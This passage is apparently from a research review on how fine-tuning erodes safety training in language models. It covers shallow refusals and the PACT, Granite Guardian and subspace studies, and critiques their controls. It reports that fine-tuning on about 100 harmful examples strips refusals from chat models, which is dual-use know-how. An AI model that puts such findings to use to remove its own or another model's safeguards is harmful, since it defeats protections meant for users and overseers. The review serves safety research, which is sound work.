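where $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. In the earlier example of a model that learns to open with "Sorry", the whole divergence comes from the first word if training changes nothing else. Many replies now have completely different content, but the model continues from "Sorry" exactly as it did before.

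Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that real safety training comes close to this. The chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". For a base Gemma model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models could already continue a refusal sensibly, so safety training mainly had to teach them to start one.

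Qi and colleagues also had the base and chat models predict the same harmful answers word by word. The two models' predictions differed much more over the first few words than later. The researchers explain that people rarely write training examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. In RL, a model that almost always opens with a refusal gets almost no practice in recovering from a harmful opening.

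This result is limited as evidence of where language drift occurs. The chat models had received other training besides safety training. They would also almost never write the harmful answers, so the measurement doesn't show how the change is spread over their actual refusals. It also doesn't cover harmless prompts, where a change in meaning would matter most.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates. This time they measured the divergence on the fine-tuned model's own replies, and it was again largest over the first few words.

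How far safety training's effect extends into a reply depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) trained models that lacked safety guardrails on pairs of safe and unsafe replies, ordered from easy to hard, and updated the reference model between stages. Compared with standard training on the same pairs, this method extended the effect further into the reply and reduced harmful answers on unfamiliar tests by 13.6 percentage points. The models kept their general abilities, and over-refusal stayed near zero. The paper did not measure language drift, but a method that changes more of each reply could also change more of its wording.

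### Constraining fifty words

PACT, a remedy for safety erosion, constrains particular words instead of positions. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, describe how it works:

1. A safety-trained model answers harmful questions.
2. At each position, the researchers compare the probabilities that this model and its base version give to every token.
3. They average the differences and keep the 50 tokens whose probabilities are higher in the safety-trained model by the largest amounts.
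4. During later fine-tuning, a KL term limits changes to the probabilities of those tokens, with more weight on the tokens with the largest differences.

The top ten tokens include "I", "cannot", "provide", "or" and a comma. Most of these occur in all kinds of text and are related to safety only because they are common in refusals.

Wang and colleagues first tested the words without training, by raising their scores or banning them while a Qwen model generated text. They did the same with 50 random tokens.

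| Change while writing | Harmful answers, safety words (%) | Harmful answers, random tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Raise their scores | 0.5 | 35.0 |
| Ban them | 41.5 | 34.0 |

The random tokens are a useful but weak control, because a model's vocabulary contains many rare tokens, and banning a token the model would hardly ever use has little effect. Fifty other common words would be a fairer comparison. Checking the text for coherence would also help, since pushing a model towards "I" and "cannot" at every step might produce nonsense that a classifier counts as safe.

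The training experiments used chat models fine-tuned on 4,500 ordinary task examples and 500 harmful ones. With Qwen and a mathematics task, PACT reduced harmful answers on the HarmBench test from 94.5% to 29.5%, while accuracy on the task fell only from 81.7% to 80.9%. When the parts of PACT were added one at a time on a news-classification task, accuracy on that task stayed between 88.5% and 89.9%.

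| Constraint during fine-tuning | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT (%) | Harmful answers, HarmBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 95.0 |
| KL term on the whole vocabulary | 36.7 | 73.0 |
| KL term on safety words only | 25.9 | 69.0 |
| With weights for each word | 18.9 | 51.5 |
| With a reference that partly ignores the prompt | 6.7 | 10.5 |
| With less of that reference later in the reply | 5.8 | 13.5 |

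Restricting the KL term to the safety words helped only a little on HarmBench. Changing the reference produced the largest improvement. When a training example contains a harmful answer, having the start of that answer in its context makes the reference model less likely to refuse, as in Qi and colleagues' experiments. PACT therefore mixes in a second prediction, which the reference model makes without the prompt.

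Besides preserving the original behaviour, the weights push the model towards refusal words, even if it has not changed at all. This happens because PACT applies the weights to the reference model's probabilities but not to those of the model in training. Suppose the reference model gives "can" and "cannot" equal probability, and "cannot" has twice the weight. The target then gives "cannot" two-thirds of the probability that the two words share. This push may help explain why Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 9.5% of HarmBench requests before fine-tuning and to none after fine-tuning with PACT.

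PACT is an effective remedy, but its success doesn't show that safety erosion occurs in 50 words, because Wang and colleagues compared the safety words with the full vocabulary during training, not with 50 equally common words under an equally strong constraint.

### Reasoning, answers and understanding

Sullivan and Koller proved that rewarding the final answer leaves the reasoning free to change, but their proof doesn't show whether safety training changes the reasoning text or how the model turns it into answers. Researchers could test this by having the original model answer questions using the safety-trained model's reasoning, and vice versa. If only the original model then gave wrong answers, the drift would probably be in the reasoning text. If only the safety-trained model did, the problem would more likely be in how it turns reasoning into answers.

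The same approach can separate drift in writing from drift in understanding. In the translation game, the receiving agent still understood human English after its partner's writing had drifted. In the picture game with human captions, the text could not drift, so any change had to be in how the agents chose and interpreted the captions.

A chat model's internal state may also contain information that its words don't show. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting, partway through a model's reply, the marker that normally opens its turn. The model's internal state at the marker distinguished harmful from harmless text much more clearly than its state at the last word before the marker. A test based only on the model's next words could therefore miss some of this information.

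### Layers

To find where in the network refusals were lost, Guo and colleagues ran a model from before and after safety erosion on the same harmful prompt. They then replaced one layer's internal state in the eroded model with the original's and checked whether the next word became more likely to begin a refusal. Replacing the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing.

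That figure is less informative than it looks. After the final layer, the model only rescales the state and converts it into a score for each word, so copying that state copies nearly the whole decision, wherever in the network the change began. The better evidence is that copying earlier states had less effect, and that the tendency to refuse was still visible in the middle layers after fine-tuning, though a stronger tendency to comply had outweighed it.

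In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) studied how safety erodes in three guard models, which screen requests for other AI systems. They fine-tuned each model on 2,000 harmless instructions, then gave it 20 harmful prompts and searched its replies for keywords. They called a reply "ambiguous" if it was neither a refusal nor a harmful answer.

| Guard model | Refusals before (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | With the remedy (%) | Ambiguous before (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
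|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85 | 0 | 75 | 15 | 100 |
| LlamaGuard | 5 | 15 | 25 | 90 | 75 |
| WildGuard | 35 | 5 | 20 | 65 | 90 |

Granite Guardian stopped refusing but did not start giving harmful answers. Hossain and colleagues describe its replies as incoherent and off topic, which sounds more like structural drift than a new tendency to comply with harmful requests. The keyword test could not establish this, however. Even before fine-tuning, 90% of LlamaGuard's replies were ambiguous, presumably because guard models are built to classify requests rather than refuse them.

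In the last layer of Granite Guardian, the distance between the average states for harmful and harmless prompts fell from 12.19 to 0.00 after fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning destroyed the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. But the distance would also fall to zero if the model had stopped responding to its input altogether. They could have checked for this by comparing prompts on two harmless subjects, such as cooking and sport.

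They also measured how much of the change lay in 32 directions they had identified as important for safety. These accounted for 77% of the size of the change in Granite Guardian and 65% in WildGuard. A random change in WildGuard's 4,096-dimensional state would have only about 9% of its size in those directions. This comparison overstates how specific the change was to safety, though, because the 32 directions include those along which the states for different prompts varied most, and many changes unrelated to safety could also be concentrated in them.

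Their remedy penalises movement in the same directions. It restored most of Granite Guardian's refusals, although movement in those directions fell by only 37%. In WildGuard the movement barely changed, from 17.21 to 17.17, while refusals rose from one to four out of 20 prompts. These results suggest that the remedy did not work simply by holding the states still. Hossain and colleagues argue that it preserved how the states for harmful and harmless prompts relate to each other. They did not test an equally strong penalty in other directions.

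### Weights and activations

Another remedy for safety erosion constrains both the weights and the activations, the numbers that pass between layers. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that constraining only one of them is not enough. Consider a layer with weights $W_0$, input $h_0$ and output $f(W_0 h_0)$. For small changes, the output changes by approximately

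$$\Delta y \approx f'(W_0 h_0) \odot (W_0\, \Delta h + \Delta W\, h_0),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 2, so an input of 3 gives an output of 6. If earlier layers change the input to 4, the output rises to 8 even though this layer's weight hasn't changed. If the input stays at 3 but the weight rises from 2 to 3, the output becomes 9.

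The argument is correct for one layer but doesn't rule out every constraint on weights. For a given prompt, a layer's input can change only if earlier weights have changed, so a tight enough constraint on all the weights would also keep the activations close to their original values. A constraint on activations, by contrast, applies only to the prompts on which the developer calculates it.

Peng and colleagues' method restricts weight updates to directions that barely affect the model's response to a set of harmful prompts, and penalises changes in features associated with refusals. Averaged over three tasks, it lowered Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 52.5% to 10.8%, while task accuracy stayed at 85%. Each constraint alone also outperformed most competing methods, and the combination did best.

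The unchanged accuracy is evidence that the method did not simply stop the model from learning. But the combination also constrained the model more than either part alone. A fairer test would compare the combination with a stronger version of each part, and with equally strong constraints in unrelated directions. The main experiments did not include these comparisons.

### Traces in unrelated text

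Narrow training can leave a constant signal in a model, present even when the text is unrelated to the training subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) describes this effect in 33 models fine-tuned on material such as false facts about baking, risky financial advice or a word-guessing game. None of this fine-tuning was meant to make the models safer, and the models trained on bad advice became less safe.

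The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. They averaged the difference between the models' activations over the first few tokens, then converted this average into words. For the baking model, the words included "Culinary". When they added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about cake. An AI agent identified the general training subject for 91% of the models when it had access to these results, and for 39% without them, even after sending 50 prompts to each model.

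The researchers then removed the signal to test whether it affected the models' predictions. They replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's along the direction of the average difference. All three models became worse at predicting their training documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, while Gemma became slightly worse. As a control, they made the same replacement along directions taken from differences between random pairs of activations. This had almost no effect in two of the models, but it also made Gemma's predictions somewhat worse, so Gemma's result for ordinary text is unclear.

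This is the most direct evidence here of where a change in language prediction occurs. A model that predicts human text better has a smaller KL divergence from human language, so removing the signal reduced language drift in Sullivan and Koller's sense. But the measurement doesn't show whether any word's meaning had changed.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces left by fine-tuning. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to the 40,000 training documents reduced the traces substantially, and in a small Llama model they fell to the level of the control. That model also learned the false facts less well. When the data contained equal amounts of ordinary text and training documents, the agent could no longer reliably identify the training subject in any of the models.

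Minder and colleagues think the signal is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by assigning a higher probability to baking text in every context. Training on near-identical refusals might similarly make a model slightly more likely to refuse any prompt. Ordinary chat training, which is much more varied, produced little or no signal.

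### Does safety have its own region?

Researchers disagree about whether safety occupies a distinct region of a model. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* that it does. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), who measured something different, argue in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* that it does not. If safety does occupy a distinct region, developers might be able to change refusals without affecting anything else.

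| | Bach and colleagues | Ponkshe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they compared | How well a model predicts the same texts before and after fine-tuning | Directions of weight changes and activations |
| Meaning of a distinct region | Predictions of harmful text respond differently to weight changes | A set of directions affects safety more than other abilities |
| Comparison | Other kinds of text | Random sets of directions of the same size |

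Bach and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on ordinary instructions and measured the loss on each text before and after training. Loss is lower when the model predicts the text better. They found that the correlation between the two sets of losses was 0.85 to 0.995 for harmful content, but −0.47 to 0.86 for the other kinds of text. They infer that fine-tuning left the region responsible for safety largely undisturbed.

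A high correlation may simply mean that the texts differ widely from one another. Suppose fine-tuning adds a random change with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each loss. If the original losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation between the losses before and after fine-tuning is about 0.71. If they have a standard deviation of 5, it is about 0.995. A change that affects every text equally also leaves the correlation unchanged. With adapter fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 had a correlation of 0.995 for harmful content, yet its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.4% to 25.5%.

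A second test mapped how the loss responded to small changes in the weights along two directions. Fine-tuning altered the shape of this map by 1.5% for harmful content and 20.4% for general text. This supports the claim that the loss behaves differently on the two kinds of text, but it doesn't show that they depend on different weights.

Ponkshe and colleagues looked for such a separation in five Llama and Qwen models. They identified the main directions in which safety or alignment training had changed the weights, then fine-tuned the models further on mathematics, harmful answers or a mixture of the two. If those directions were specific to safety, they should matter more for harmful behaviour than for mathematics.

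The researchers found no such difference. They trained a small Qwen model on the mixture and kept only the part of its update in the top half of these directions. The resulting model scored 55% in mathematics and 1.80 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. With random sets of directions of the same size, it scored 52% to 53% in mathematics and 1.63 to 1.68 for harmfulness. Removing the top directions reduced both the mathematics gain and the harmfulness, so these directions seem to affect the model's behavior generally rather than just its safety.

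In the models with dedicated safety training, the weight changes from that training overlapped more with changes from training on mathematics than with changes from training on harmful data. This overlap is a reason to worry about side effects of safety training, but it doesn't show that the models got worse at mathematics or language.

The method could still miss a small safety region. One important safety direction shared by two sets of 200 directions adds only 0.005 to an overlap score that runs from 0 to 1. Such a miss would matter if refusal depends on just a few directions, as Guo and colleagues argue.

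Both findings could be true. Imagine a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$. Its mathematics score depends on $a + b$, and its tendency to refuse depends on $1.1a + 0.9b$. The directions that change the two fastest are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.995. But raising $a$ by 1 and lowering $b$ by 1 increases the tendency to refuse by 0.2 and leaves mathematics unchanged. A developer can therefore adjust safety separately even though it has no region of its own in this model.

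Bach and colleagues' remedy is to look for updates of this kind. They made Llama 3.1 worse at predicting harmful text while limiting the damage to its predictions of ordinary instructions. Harmful answers fell from 25.5% to 3.0%, and mathematics accuracy rose from 72.4% to 76.5%. The result is useful in practice but doesn't show where safety is located, since the same result would be possible in the example with two weights.

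### From a remedy to a location

If constraining one part of a model stops drift, the drift may have occurred in that part, or the constraint may have reduced change throughout the model. After Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 100 harmless examples, it gave harmful answers 75.4% of the time, and its general-knowledge score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. When they used an adapter instead, the model gave harmful answers 2.4% of the time and scored 68.2%. The adapter did not target safety, but it protected both safety and knowledge, probably because it limited how much the model could change.

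Testing whether the last layers matter requires a control that constrains other layers equally strongly. Suppose safety training makes a model misinterpret 20 of 100 harmless sentences, and constraining the last layers reduces this to 8. If constraining the early layers instead reduces it to 9, the benefit probably comes from the model changing less overall. If constraining the early layers only reduces it to 19, there is good reason to think the last layers matter.

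Researchers could match the strength of the two constraints by adjusting them until the models learn to refuse equally well, or until they have the same KL divergence from the original model on a separate set of prompts. Constraining the same number of words or weights doesn't make the constraints equally strong, because fifty rare words are much easier to keep fixed than fifty common ones.

| Experiment | Comparison with another place | Subject |
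|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, changing words during writing | Random tokens, probably much rarer | How refusal words affect safety, without training |
| Wang and colleagues, constraining words during training | Full vocabulary, but no other set of 50 words | Safety erosion |
| Guo and colleagues, copying internal states | Other layers | Safety erosion |
| Ponkshe and colleagues, filtering weight changes | Random directions, same number | Mainly safety erosion |
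| Minder and colleagues, removing a signal | Random differences between activations | Narrow training, mostly unrelated to safety |
| Hossain and colleagues, penalising movement in activations | None | Safety erosion |
| Peng and colleagues, constraining weights and activations | None in the main experiments | Safety erosion |

Even a good control can't show where a change began. A fault in an early layer might affect language only through the last layers, so constraining either could prevent the drift. If a constraint doesn't prevent it, the same change may have occurred another way. It would also help to restore one part of the trained model to its original state and check whether the language recovers.

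None of these experiments applied such a control to word meanings during safety training. Researchers could start with harmless sentences that a model misinterprets only after refusal training. They would restore the original weights a few layers at a time, keeping the size of the change constant, and have the model translate the same sentences again. They would also need to check whether the model still refuses harmful requests, because restoring enough of the original weights would recover its language by undoing the safety training.
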